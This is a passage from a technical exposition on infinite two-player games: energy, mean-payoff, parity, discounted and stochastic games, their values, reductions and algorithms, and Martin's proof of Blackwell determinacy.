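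The same description fits every energy game in which the rule applies to player 2. Player 1 wins with open credit exactly if the value is above −∞, and player 2 wins exactly if he can force a payoff of −∞. The undetermined states are those where the value is −∞ but player 2 can only approach it. This is consistent with Borel determinacy because the two definitions of winning come from different win-or-lose games. Player 1's definition comes from the game in which she announces her credit before the first move, and player 2 wins that game in the example. Player 2's definition comes from the game in which she names her credit after seeing the whole infinite play, and she wins that game in the example.

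Anand and colleagues identify the undetermined states using two games that are determined. Player 1 wins from the same states as in the energy game without the fairness rule. Player 2 wins from the same states as in the fair mean-payoff game, where he must obey the rule and push the lower limit of the averages below 0. In the two-state example, neither player wins from the first state, because Player 2 can drain any fixed amount before leaving but the average of every fair play tends to 0.

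Energy games remain determined if the fairness rule applies to player 1, because a strategy of player 2 that beats the credit *nW* can again be extended to one that beats every credit. Fair mean-payoff games are determined whichever player the rule binds, but attaining the value can then take infinite memory. In one example, player 1 owns a loop with payoff 1 per round, and the fairness rule for a marked arrow forces her to make a detour with lower payoffs infinitely often. If she makes the detour after every *k* rounds, her average stays below 1 but gets closer to 1 as *k* grows, so finite memory is enough for any threshold below the value. To attain the value itself, she can go round the loop once before the first detour, twice before the second and so on, which makes the detours so rare that her average tends to 1. This strategy uses infinite memory, and no finite-memory strategy attains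 the value.

### Searching for the value

Threshold games can also be used to approximate a value by bisection, given an interval that contains the value and an algorithm that solves the games. Each step tests whether player 1 can guarantee at least *x*, the midpoint of the current interval. If she can, the value is at least *x*, and otherwise it is at most *x*, so each step halves the interval.

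For the loop that player 1 should leave late, a search that starts with the interval from 0 to 2 goes as follows.

| Threshold | Can player 1 guarantee it? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 to 1 |
| 1/2 | yes | 1/2 to 1 |
| 3/4 | yes | 3/4 to 1 |
| 7/8 | yes | 7/8 to 1 |

Eleven questions shrink the interval to less than 0.001, and each further question halves it. Bertrand and colleagues give the number of questions as the logarithm of 1/ε for an interval of fixed length.

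The search could test either whether player 1 has a strategy that guarantees *x* or whether the value is at least *x*. The answers differ only if *x* is the value and player 1 has no optimal strategy. This happens at the threshold 1 in the first row of the table, where the answer to the second question is "yes". A search that uses the second question would then continue in the interval from 1 to 2 and approach 1 from above. Both searches find the value.

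If the payoffs are whole numbers, the search can end with an exact answer. In an ordinary energy game with 100 states and weights of at most 10 in absolute value, a credit of 1,000 is enough if any finite credit is. One test therefore determines whether the value is finite, and if it is, ten more find the smallest credit that works. Without such a bound, the search would keep trying larger numbers forever when the value is infinite.

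### Ranking plays without numbers

Thresholds make sense even without numerical payoffs, as long as we know which plays improve on a fixed play π. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2025) describes a player's preferences with a relation between plays. The relation is *ω-automatic*, meaning that a finite automaton with a parity acceptance condition reads two plays side by side, one state of each at a time, and accepts the pair if the player prefers the second play.

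A win-or-lose objective is a special case, in which the player prefers every winning play to every losing one. The framework also covers reaching a target as quickly as possible, and discounted sums with λ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It doesn't cover mean payoff in general, because no finite automaton can always determine which of two plays has the higher average. But a relation can express preferences that no payoff function can. For example, someone who weighs cost, performance and reliability may prefer the second of three options to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

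Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of a value to such relations in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*. The value of a state is the set of plays π starting there for which player 1 has a strategy whose every play improves on π. An optimal strategy is a single strategy that does this for all π in the set. For a numerical payoff, the set contains the plays whose payoff she can guarantee to match or beat, so this is the usual notion of value in another form.

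The set cannot always be reduced to its best members, because it may have none. Suppose that player 1 wants to reach a target as late as possible and considers never reaching it the worst outcome. If she can wait as long as she likes before moving to the target, her value contains every play. None of these plays is best, so she has no optimal strategy.

Player 1 may also have no optimal strategy because some plays are incomparable. Suppose there are two targets, and one play is at least as good as another if it visits every target the other visits. From her first state, player 1 can move to either target, where the token then stays. One strategy matches a play that visits the first target and another matches a play that visits the second, but no strategy matches both.

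In such games, the definition of player 2's aim matters. Bruyère and colleagues give him the reverse relation in two-player games, so he prefers π to ρ whenever player 1 prefers ρ to π. In the threshold game for π, player 2 instead wants a play that does not improve on π for player 1, so his relation is the complement of player 1's. When payoffs are numbers, these two opponents differ only in how they treat ties, but when some plays are incomparable, they can differ much more.

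Consider a game with two targets, Red and Blue, where the token stays once it arrives. Player 1 moves first, either to Blue or to a state called Fork, from which player 2 moves to Red or Blue. Let π be the play that goes through Fork to Red. Player 1 can't guarantee a play at least as good as π, because player 2 can avoid Red. If player 2's preference relation is the reverse of player 1's, he would have to guarantee a play that visits no target except Red, and he can't, because player 1 can go straight to Blue. So π is in neither player's value. If player 2 has the complementary relation instead, he only has to avoid Red, which he can do. For any play π, the plays at least as good as π form a Borel set, so every threshold game is determined when player 2 has the complementary relation. The plays outside player 1's value are then exactly those for which player 2 can prevent her from getting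 a play at least as good.

Bruyère and colleagues use the complement for games with more than two players, where the others cooperate to keep one player from improving on an agreed play. In the two-player game, the reverse relation still gives a counterpart to the inequality between lower and upper value. If π₁ is in player 1's value and π₂ is in player 2's, the corresponding strategies produce a play that is, for player 1, at least as good as π₁ and no better than π₂. If the relation is transitive, π₂ is therefore at least as good for player 1 as π₁.

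A finite automaton can recognise the value, even when the value is an infinite set of infinite plays. While it reads a play π, the automaton tracks a second play in the game. It guesses one move at player 1's states, follows every move at player 2's states, and runs the preference automaton along each resulting play to check that the play improves on π. If the game has *n* states and the preference automaton has *k*, the recognising automaton needs 1 + *n*²*k* states. If π ends in a repeating cycle, deciding whether it belongs to the value is as hard as solving a parity game. Deciding whether player 1 has an optimal strategy may be much harder, and the best known algorithm takes doubly exponential time.

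Bruyère and Raskin identify a class of relations for which the value is again a single level of quality. These relations are transitive, rank any two plays as better, worse or equally good, and have only finitely many classes of equally good plays. The value is one of these classes, and both players have optimal strategies, as they do when a payoff function takes only finitely many values.

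## Finite graphs: computing values and turning parity into an average

Martin's theorem shows that every state of a game with a Borel payoff has a value, but it gives no method for finding the value. On finite graphs, algorithms can find the exact value of every state for discounted-sum, mean-payoff and parity objectives, along with strategies that attain these values. The algorithms rely on constraints between the values of neighbouring states.

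### Equations between neighbouring states

Let *v*(*s*) be the value of state *s* in a discounted game, and *w*(*s*, *t*) the weight of the arrow from *s* to *t*. If the token moves from *s* to *t*, the play pays *w*(*s*, *t*) at once, and everything after that counts λ times as much as it would in a game that starts at *t*. Player 1 takes the best successor at her states and player 2 the worst for her at his, so

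*v*(*s*) = max over arrows *s* → *t* of *w*(*s*, *t*) + λ*v*(*t*) if player 1 owns *s*,

*v*(*s*) = min over arrows *s* → *t* of *w*(*s*, *t*) + λ*v*(*t*) if player 2 owns *s*.

These are the *optimality equations*, one for each state, and they have at most one solution. Suppose *x* and *y* both solve them, and let *d* be the largest difference between *x*(*s*) and *y*(*s*) at any state. For every arrow, *w* + λ*x*(*t*) and *w* + λ*y*(*t*) differ by at most λ*d*. If two lists differ by at most λ*d* in each entry, so do their maxima and their minima. So *x*(*s*) and *y*(*s*) differ by at most λ*d* at every state, which means *d* ≤ λ*d*. Since λ is below 1, *d* must be 0.

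The same estimate shows that a solution exists. Suppose we start with any numbers and repeatedly substitute them into the right-hand sides. The change in each round is at most λ times the change in the previous round, so the numbers converge to a solution of the equations. This procedure is called *value iteration*.

The solution *v* gives the value of each state and provides both players with positional optimal strategies. If player 1 always chooses an arrow that attains the maximum, then every move from *s* to *t*, by either player, satisfies *w* + λ*v*(*t*) ≥ *v*(*s*). So after *k* moves, the discounted sum so far plus λᵏ times *v* of the current state is at least *v* of the starting state. The term with λᵏ tends to 0, so the payoff of the whole play is at least *v* of the starting state. By the same argument, player 2 can hold the payoff to at most this value by always choosing an arrow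 that attains the minimum.

### A two-state example

Take λ = ½ and two states, Left and Right. Player 1 owns Left, where she can stay for a weight of 2 or cross to Right for a weight of 1. Player 2 owns Right, where he can stay for a weight of 6 or cross to Left for a weight of 7. With *x* for the value of Left and *y* for the value of Right, the equations are

*x* = max(2 + *x*/2, 1 + *y*/2) and *y* = min(6 + *y*/2, 7 + *x*/2).

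Value iteration starting from *x* = *y* = 0 gives the following numbers. The row for *k* moves contains the values of the game that stops after *k* moves.

| Moves | Left | Player 1's better move | Right | Player 2's better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | stay | 6 | stay |
| 2 | 4 | cross | 8 | cross |
| 3 | 5 | cross | 9 | cross |
| 4 | 5.5 | cross | 9.5 | cross |
| 5 | 5.75 | cross | 9.75 | cross |

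With one move left, each player takes the better immediate weight. With more moves left, both cross. Player 1 accepts a weight one unit lower to move the token to Right, where the next weight is at least 6. Player 2 accepts a weight one unit higher to move the token away from Right.

The numbers approach 6 and 10, and the error halves in every round. These limits are the exact values because 6 = 1 + 10/2 and 10 = 7 + 6/2, and neither player gains by staying. Staying would reduce player 1's payoff to 2 + 6/2 = 5 and increase player 2's loss to 6 + 10/2 = 11.

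Value iteration is slow if λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.999, it can take about 693 rounds to halve the error.

### When the equations have too many solutions

Without discounting, the estimate that made the solution unique gives only *d* ≤ *d*, which does not constrain *d*. Brihaye and colleagues show what can happen with a total payoff, which they define as the lower limit of the running totals rather than the upper limit.

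Their example has three states, here called X, Y and Z. From X the token must go to Y, with weight 2, and from Z it must go to Y, with weight 1. Player 1 owns Y and can move to X with weight −2 or to Z with weight −1. If she starts at Y, always going through X gives running totals −2, 0, −2, 0, ..., with lower limit −2, while always going through Z gives −1, 0, −1, 0, ..., with lower limit −1. Going through Z is therefore better for her, and the values of X, Y and Z are 1, −1 and 0.

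The equations are

*x* = 2 + *y*, *y* = max(−2 + *x*, −1 + *z*) and *z* = 1 + *y*.

The values (1, −1, 0) solve the equations, but so does (1 + *a*, −1 + *a*, *a*) for every number *a*. One of these solutions, (2, 0, 1), lists the values of the same game when the total payoff is the upper limit, so the two payoffs have the same equations despite having different values. The equations also do not identify an optimal strategy. In every solution −2 + *x* equals −1 + *z*, so the two moves from Y look equally good, although one leads to a payoff of −2 and the other to −1.

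Value iteration from (0, 0, 0) gives (2, −1, 1), then (1, 0, 0), and alternates between these two forever, so it never reaches (1, −1, 0). But if we divide each triple by the number of moves, the results tend to 0, the mean payoff from all three states. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson's algorithm for mean-payoff games works this way.

Brihaye and colleagues find total payoffs by changing the game so that it can end. At any point, even before the first move, player 2 may ask to stop with the current running total as the payoff, and player 1 may veto his request, but at most *K* times. The game from X has value 1, but if player 1 had no veto, player 2 would stop at once with a payoff of 0. One veto is enough in this game. Once she has used it, she goes through Z every time, so the running total alternates between 2 and 1 and he can't stop below 1.

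In general, if the total payoff of a play is finite, the running total eventually stays at or above it and keeps returning to it. Player 1 therefore has to veto only early requests. Brihaye and colleagues prove that if all values are finite, some *K* polynomial in the number of states *n* and the largest weight *W* gives the right values. Their algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that its running time is also polynomial in *n* and *W*. This is weaker than polynomial time, because writing down *W* takes only about log *W* digits. They suggest first finding the mean payoff and subtracting it from every weight, so that the total payoff measures how much the sum fluctuates around the average.

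### Why positional strategies are enough

A game is *positionally determined* if each player has a positional strategy that is optimal from every state or, in a win-or-lose game, wins from every state where that player can win. Parity games and mean-payoff games on finite graphs are both positionally determined. Żyndul (2026) credits the result for mean payoff to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, who published it in 1979. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla, and independently Andrzej Mostowski, proved it for parity in 1991.

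The mean-payoff result follows from the discounted one by letting λ tend to 1. If every weight is *c*, the discounted sum is *c*/(1 − λ), so multiplying it by 1 − λ gives *c*. If a play eventually repeats one cycle forever, 1 − λ times its discounted sum tends to the average weight of that cycle as λ tends to 1.

On a finite graph, each player has only finitely many positional strategies. For each λ, the discounted game has an optimal pair of positional strategies, so some pair σ and τ is optimal for infinitely many values of λ tending to 1. From a state *s*, σ and τ produce a play that eventually repeats a cycle forever. Let *a* be the average weight of this cycle.

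To see that σ guarantees player 1 an average of at least *a* from *s*, consider any cycle that player 2 could reach and repeat forever against σ. Since σ is optimal for each of the chosen values of λ, the discounted sum of the play that does this is at least the discounted value. Multiplying by 1 − λ and letting λ tend to 1 shows that the cycle has average at least *a*. Now take any play against σ, and cut out each cycle as soon as the token completes it. At most *n* − 1 moves are left over at any time, and everything cut out has an average of at least *a*, so the long-run average is also at least *a*. The same argument shows that τ holds player 1 to at most *a*, so *a* is the value of *s*.

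The proof uses finiteness twice, for the number of positional strategies and for the bound on the leftover moves. It also shows that the value is the average weight of a simple cycle, so if the weights are integers, it is a fraction with denominator at most *n*. If the value is at least 0, σ allows only cycles with total weight at least 0, so player 1 also wins the energy game with a credit of *nW*.

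Because only cycles determine the payoff, the game can be finite. Żyndul describes a version that ends when a state first repeats, and its payoff is the average weight of the loop. With *n* states, the game ends after at most *n* moves, and its value is the same as in the infinite game. For a parity objective, the highest priority on the loop decides the winner.

Positional strategies are enough only because the path leading into the loop doesn't count. Żyndul proves that they are no longer enough when the payoff is the average of the whole play, including that path. Deciding whether player 1 can get at least 0 is then at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. In the proof, the players set the truth values of a formula's variables by moving the token through one of two states for each variable. Player 2 then picks a clause that he thinks is false, and player 1 picks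 a literal in it that she thinks is true. If she is right, the token returns to a state it has already visited, and the play ends with a total of 0. If not, the state is new, and one further arrow lowers the total to −1. The path to the loop records all the earlier choices, which a positional strategy can't take into account.

### From priorities to weights

A *reduction* translates each game of one type into a game of another, so that solving the second game solves the first. Dell'Erba, Dumas and Schewe (2026) describe a hierarchy of graph games in which simple reductions lead from parity games to mean-payoff games and then to discounted games, and a further step leads to games with chance.

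A parity game on *n* states becomes a mean-payoff game when every edge leaving a state of priority *p* gets the weight (−*n*)ᵖ. Even priorities have positive weights and odd priorities negative ones, and each priority outweighs all lower ones together.

**The highest priority on a cycle determines the sign of its average.** Consider a cycle that visits no state twice, and let *p* be its highest priority. At least one weight on the cycle is (−*n*)ᵖ, and any others of priority *p* have the same sign. There are at most *n* − 1 remaining weights, each of absolute value at most *n*ᵖ⁻¹, so their sum has absolute value at most (*n* − 1)*n*ᵖ⁻¹, which is less than *n*ᵖ. The sum of all the weights is therefore positive if *p* is even and negative if *p* is odd.

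For example, suppose a graph of three states contains a cycle with priorities 3, 2 and 2. The weights are (−3)³ = −27, 9 and 9. Their average is −3, which is negative, as it should be when the highest priority is odd. With powers of −2 instead, the weights would be −8, 4 and 4, and their average of 0 would not determine a winner.

Player 1 wins the parity game if the value is positive, and player 2 wins if it is negative. The value can't be 0, because it is the average of a cycle that visits no state twice. Suppose that it is positive, and let player 1 use her positional optimal strategy. Every cycle the strategy allows then has a positive average, and therefore an even highest priority. If an odd priority *p* were the highest to recur infinitely often in some play, the token would at some point go from a state of priority *p* back to the same state without meeting a higher priority. This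 part of the play would contain a cycle with no repeated states and highest priority *p*, which the strategy doesn't allow. So player 1 wins the parity game with the same strategy. If the value is negative, player 2 wins in the same way. The reduction thus also proves that parity games on finite graphs are positionally determined.

In the four-state game from the beginning, with priorities 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A, B, C and D, the weights are −4, 16, −64 and 256. Circling between A and B gives an average of 6, ending in C gives −64 and ending in D gives 256. Player 1 moves from A to B and player 2 moves from B back to A, so the value of A is 6 and player 1 wins the parity game from there.

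### From an average to a discounted sum

The proof that mean-payoff games are positionally determined used values of λ that tend to 1, but a reduction needs one particular λ, which the cutting argument provides.

Let *a* be the mean-payoff value of the starting state, and let player 1 use a positional strategy that is optimal for the mean payoff. After *k* moves, all but at most *n* − 1 moves belong to completed cycles with an average of at least *a*. The running total is therefore at least

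*ka* − 2(*n* − 1)*W*.

The discounted sum equals (1 − λ) times the sum, over all *k* ≥ 1, of λᵏ⁻¹ times the running total after *k* moves. Putting in the bound and using the fact that 1 + 2λ + 3λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)², we find that

(1 − λ) × (discounted sum) ≥ *a* − 2(*n* − 1)*W*(1 − λ).

Player 2's optimal strategy gives the corresponding upper bound. So the discounted value, multiplied by 1 − λ, differs from the mean-payoff value by at most 2(*n* − 1)*W*(1 − λ).

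Two different fractions with denominators of at most *n* are at least 1/*n*² apart, so an error below 1/(2*n*²) is small enough to identify the mean-payoff value. The discount factor

λ = 1 − 1/(4*n*³*W*)

achieves this. The bound on the running total also shows how long undiscounted value iteration must run. After 4*n*³*W* rounds, the result divided by the number of rounds is again within 1/(2*n*²) of the mean payoff.

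For the cycle with priorities 3, 2 and 2, where *n* = 3 and *W* = 27, the formula gives λ = 1 − 1/2916. Starting from the state of priority 3, the discounted sum times 1 − λ is about −3.004, close to the average of −3. A factor as low as ½ can give the wrong winner. Starting from the state just after the one of priority 3, the weights are 9, 9, −27, repeating, and with λ = ½ the discounted sum is about 7.7, which is positive even though player 1 loses this cycle.

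A parity game with 100 states and priorities up to 10 leads to weights as large as 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. The discount factor is then 1 − 1/(4 × 10²⁶), and value iteration could need more than 10²⁶ rounds to halve its error. The translation is quick because the numbers have fewer than 30 digits, but algorithms whose running time grows with *W* are too slow for the resulting game.

### From discounting to chance

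A *simple stochastic game* has two final states, one winning for player 1 and the other for player 2. Besides the players' states, it has chance states, from which the token moves at random with fixed probabilities. Player 1 wants to maximize the probability of reaching her final state.

A discount factor λ can be read as the probability that the game continues. In the modified game, whenever the token follows an arrow of weight *w*, play continues with probability λ. Otherwise the game ends in a lottery that player 1 wins with probability (*w* + *W*)/(2*W*). This probability is 1 for the highest possible weight, *W*, and 0 for the lowest, −*W*.

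The probability that the game ends just after the first move is 1 − λ, after the second (1 − λ)λ, after the third (1 − λ)λ², and so on. Adding up player 1's chances of winning the lottery in each case gives

½ + (1 − λ) × (discounted sum) / (2*W*).

The same strategies are therefore optimal in both games, and the discounted value is at least 0 if and only if player 1 can win with probability at least ½. In the two-state example, *W* = 7, so player 1 wins from Left, which has value 6, with probability ½ + 3/14 = 5/7, and from Right, which has value 10, with probability 6/7. These numbers satisfy the new optimality equations. If player 1 crosses from Left, the game ends with probability ½ in a lottery that she wins with probability 8/14, and otherwise continues from Right, so she wins with probability ½ · 8/14 + ½ · 6/7 = 5/7.

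Strictly, the only chance moves in simple stochastic games are fair coin tosses. A few tosses can produce any required fraction, and the number of states needed grows only with the number of digits in the fraction.

### How long it takes to find the winner

Positional strategies make it easy to check who wins. To verify that a positional strategy guarantees player 1 an average of at least *x*, we delete player 1's unused arrows and test whether the remaining graph has a reachable cycle with an average below *x*. An algorithm can do this in polynomial time, without listing all the cycles. If player 1 can't guarantee *x*, player 2 has a positional strategy that proves it, and we can check that strategy just as easily.

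Complexity theorists express this by placing the problem in NP ∩ coNP. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has one. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) lists integer factorisation as another well-known problem in both classes. In 1998 Marcin Jurdziński proved that certificates for parity games can be unique. For example, the optimality equations for the corresponding discounted game have only one solution, which can serve as the certificate.

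None of this shows how to find a certificate quickly, and there are exponentially many positional strategies to search. *Strategy improvement* starts with any positional strategy of player 1 and computes player 2's best reply and the resulting payoff from each state. It then switches player 1's move wherever another arrow would be better according to these payoffs, and repeats.

Suppose player 1 begins the two-state game with "always stay". From Left she gets 4. From Right, player 2's best move is to cross, which gives her 7 + 4/2 = 9. Crossing from Left would then give her 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she switches to "always cross". Player 2's best move is still to cross, and the payoffs rise to 6 from Left and 10 from Right. No further switch helps her, so "always cross" is optimal.

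The payoffs never fall, so the procedure can't return to an earlier strategy, but Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which common versions take exponentially many steps. Randomised versions have better guarantees. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) studies one whose running time is subexponential, meaning it grows more slowly than any exponential function of the game's size.

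In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues greatly improved the best time bound for solving parity games. Their algorithm, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, takes about *n*^(log *m* + 6) steps for *n* states and *m* different priorities, compared with the earlier bound of *n*^O(√*n*). With eight priorities, for example, the new bound is about *n*⁹. The exponent grows only with the logarithm of the number of priorities, so the running time is slightly more than polynomial. In *Attractors Is All You Need*, van der Heijden announced a faster algorithm that takes time proportional to *n*²(*n* + *m*), where *m* is now the number of arrows.

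Mean-payoff games can also be approached through *linear programming*, the problem of making a linear expression as large or small as possible subject to linear inequalities. If player 1 owns every state of a discounted game, the values are the smallest numbers that satisfy *v*(*s*) ≥ *w*(*s*, *t*) + λ*v*(*t*) for every arrow, which is a linear program. If player 2 owns some states, the inequalities there point the other way and he wants the largest numbers, so no single expression is obviously the one to minimise. According to *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025), parity and mean-payoff games can nevertheless be translated into a single linear program. The paper also describes how researchers used games that are hard for strategy improvement to show that several versions of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, are not polynomial.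 Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, translate simple stochastic games into a more general kind of optimisation problem, in which the unknown is a matrix.

Translating the games into linear programs makes the coefficients grow exponentially. This was an obstacle because, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the number of operations in the known polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming depended on how many digits the data have. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm without this dependence. Operations on very long numbers still take a long time, so the new algorithm does not by itself make the translated games easy to solve.

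A polynomial-time algorithm for the games themselves appeared at about the same time. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists one that finds an optimal strategy in any zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, meaning that the players take turns and see every move. These games include simple stochastic games, and whether those could be solved in polynomial time had long been a famous open problem. Each reduction in the chain adds only polynomially many states and digits, so parity, mean-payoff and discounted games can now be solved in polynomial time too, whether or not van der Heijden's direct algorithm for parity proves correct.

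## Simultaneous moves and chance: values as expected payoffs

The algorithms for graph games require players to take turns. In matching pennies, Ada and the Devil move simultaneously, and if neither may randomize, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1. The two values are equal if both players may randomize and we evaluate each pair of strategies by its expected payoff.

Suppose Ada says "Heads" with probability *p*. She wins with probability *p* if the Devil says "Heads" and with probability 1 − *p* if he says "Tails", so her guarantee is the smaller of these numbers. This guarantee is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The Devil can keep her probability of winning at 1/2 by tossing a fair coin to choose his answer. So the lower value is at least 1/2, the upper value is at most 1/2, and the value is 1/2.

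### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann's *minimax theorem*, published in 1928, is a general result of this kind. It covers every single-round game in which both players choose at the same time from finitely many moves. If the players may choose at random, the game has a value, and both players have optimal strategies.

The proof is geometric. For each random choice of player 2, we list player 1's average payoffs, one for each of her moves. These lists form a convex set *C*, because mixing two random choices of player 2 mixes their lists. Each list in *C* has a largest entry, and the upper value *U* is the smallest of these largest entries. The set *D* of all lists whose entries are all below *U* is also convex and shares no list with *C*, so a flat surface separates the two sets. There are therefore weights, one for each of player 1's moves, that give every list in *C* a weighted sum at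 least as high as that of any list in *D*.

No weight is negative, because the entries in *D* can be as low as we like, and a negative weight would make the weighted sums in *D* arbitrarily high. We can therefore scale the weights to add up to 1 and use them as probabilities. The weighted sums in *D* come as close to *U* as we like, so the weighted sums in *C* are all at least *U*. If player 1 chooses her moves with these probabilities, she gets at least *U* on average against every choice of player 2.

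In matching pennies, if the Devil says "Heads" with probability *q*, Ada's list is (*q*, 1 − *q*). These lists form the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The larger entry is smallest at the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), so *U* = 1/2. The line on which the two entries add up to 1 separates the segment from the lists with both entries below 1/2. This line gives the two entries equal weight, so Ada's optimal strategy is to toss a fair coin.

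The result extends to any fixed number of rounds by backward induction, with the values of one-round games as labels. Suppose Ada wins if she matches the Devil at least once in two rounds. After a match in the first round, the label is 1. After a mismatch, one ordinary round of matching pennies remains, so the label is 1/2. The first round therefore pays Ada 1 for a match and 1/2 for a mismatch. Flipping a fair coin is optimal for both players, and the value is 3/4.

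### A probability for every set of plays

In a longer game, a randomized strategy assigns a probability to each available move after every history. The players choose independently in each round, so the probability of a finite history is the product of the probabilities of all the moves in it, including any chance moves in the rules. For example, if Ada tosses a fair coin in each round and the Devil says "Heads" with probability 3/4, both say "Heads" in the first two rounds with probability (1/2 · 3/4)² = 9/64.

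These numbers determine a probability for every Borel set of plays, just as the rule for a fair coin determines the probability that infinitely many tosses come up heads. The outcome of two strategies is now the *expected payoff*, the average of *f* over all plays under these probabilities. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the expected payoff is the probability that the play is in player 1's objective. The definitions of lower value, upper value and ε-optimal strategy stay the same.

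Turn-based games without chance keep the same values when values are defined as expected payoffs. If a strategy guarantees player 1 at least *x* in every play, it also guarantees her an expected payoff of at least *x* against an opponent who randomizes, and the same is true for player 2.

A player could also toss all the coins in advance to pick one deterministic strategy at random. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) explains that, by a theorem of Kuhn, the two ways of randomizing lead to the same probabilities over plays against any opponent. Once player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 therefore gains nothing by randomizing his reply, because the expected payoff is an average over deterministic replies, and at least one of them gives a payoff as low as the average or lower.

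The expected payoff may be undefined if *f* is unbounded. Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it comes up heads, and the payoff is (−2)ⁿ if this happens on toss *n*. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so every even *n* contributes 1 to the expected payoff and every odd *n* contributes −1, and the sum does not converge. The general theorem below therefore assumes bounded payoffs. It does not cover turn-based games with chance in which player 1 receives the sum of all rewards, since that sum can be unbounded. *Determinacy in Stochastic Games with Unbounded Payoff Functions* (Brázdil, Kučera and Novotný, 2012) proves separately that these games have a value, even on infinite graphs, and that the value is the same whether or not the players may randomize.

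The order in which one takes the average and the limit also matters. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round whether player 1 gains or loses 1. Her expected running total is 0 after every round, so its lower limit is 0. But with probability 1 her actual running total falls below every bound, so its lower limit is −∞. Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987) give an example of this kind in *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game* and credit it to Abraham Neyman.

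### Blackwell's question

In 1969 David Blackwell introduced infinite games in which, in every round, both players simultaneously choose a move from a finite set and then learn the other's choice. He proved that such a game has a value if player 1's objective is a countable intersection of open sets, as a Büchi objective is. According to Maitra and Sudderth's *Stochastic Games with Borel Payoffs*, he conjectured that this holds for every Borel objective. By 1996 Vervoort had extended the result to countable unions of countable intersections of open sets, using a method similar to Morton Davis's for turn-based games.

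Martin (1998) proved the whole conjecture in *The determinacy of Blackwell games*. Maitra and Sudderth present the theorem for games with countably many states and finitely many moves for each player. In every round the players choose their moves simultaneously, and chance then picks the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the two moves. By the theorem, the game has a value from every state if the payoff is a bounded Borel function of the play.

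Blackwell's own games are a special case. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) notes that one can treat each history as a state, which gives countably many states and no chance moves. Turn-based games are another special case, in which only one player has a real choice in each state. The theorem requires finite sets of moves because even a one-round game may have no value if both players have infinitely many moves.

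Threshold objectives gave the value in turn-based games without chance, but they don't work here because a single play determines only whether its own payoff is at least *x*, not whether the *expected* payoff is. Martin constructed a different turn-based game, without chance, in which the players make and challenge claims about expected payoffs.

### A game of claims

We can assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, since rescaling them rescales the value. The *result* of a round consists of the two moves and the next state.

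The game of claims starts with a number *v*, player 1's claim about how much the real game is worth to her. In each round she supports her current claim with more detailed ones, and player 2 tests one of these:

- Player 1 names a function φ that gives each possible result a number between 0 and 1. She is claiming that the rest of the game is worth at least φ(*x*) to her after the result *x*. The one-round game in which she receives φ(*x*) must have a value of at least her current claim.
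- Player 2 picks a result *x*. The next round starts from that result, with φ(*x*) as the current claim.

The results that player 2 picks form a play of the real game. Player 1 wins if the payoff of this play is at least the lower limit of her claims. Low claims are easy to meet, but the rule requires her to claim enough to justify her earlier ones. She always has a legal move, since she may claim 1 for every result.

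The two-round version of matching pennies has value 3/4. If Ada starts by claiming 3/4, she can then claim 1 after a match and 1/2 after a mismatch. If the Devil tests the mismatch, she claims 1 after a match in the second round and 0 after another mismatch. Whatever he tests, she ends up with either a match and the claim 1 or no match and the claim 0. She repeats that claim forever and wins.

If she starts with 0.8, the Devil wins. She must claim at least 0.6 for one of the two mismatches, "Heads" against "Tails" or "Tails" against "Heads", because otherwise he could toss a fair coin and keep the value of the one-round game below (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, which the rule forbids. He tests that mismatch. For the same reason, she must claim at least 0.2 for a mismatch in the second round, and he tests that one too. The payoff is now 0, but in each later round she must claim at least as much for some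 result as her current claim. He keeps testing such a result, so her claims never fall below 0.2.

Player 1's objective in the game of claims is Borel, because *f* is a Borel function. She has uncountably many moves, but Borel determinacy holds for move sets of any size, so for every opening claim *v* one of the players has a winning strategy. If player 1 wins with *v*, she also wins with any smaller opening claim, by making the same moves afterwards. So player 1 wins with opening claims below some threshold, and player 2 wins against those above it. This threshold is the value of the real game, as the next two arguments show.

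### A winning strategy for player 1

Suppose player 1 can win the game of claims that starts with *v*. In the real game, her winning strategy gives her a first function φ, and she makes the random choice that is optimal in the one-round game with payoffs φ(*x*). After the round, she pretends that player 2 tested the actual result, takes the next function from her strategy and continues.

Whatever player 2 does, player 1's next claim is on average at least her current one, so her claims form a *submartingale*. They also stay between 0 and 1, and a bounded submartingale converges with probability 1 to a limit whose average is at least the starting number, here *v*. Since she follows a winning strategy, the payoff of every play is at least the limit of the claims. Her expected payoff is therefore at least *v*, and so is the lower value.

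### A winning strategy for player 2

Now suppose player 2 can win the game of claims that starts with *v*. His winning strategy responds to player 1's claims, but she makes none in the real game, so he has to work out which claims she might have made.

For each possible result *x* of the first round, let ψ(*x*) be the infimum of φ(*x*) over all legal functions φ that his winning strategy would answer by testing *x*, or 1 if his strategy never tests *x*.

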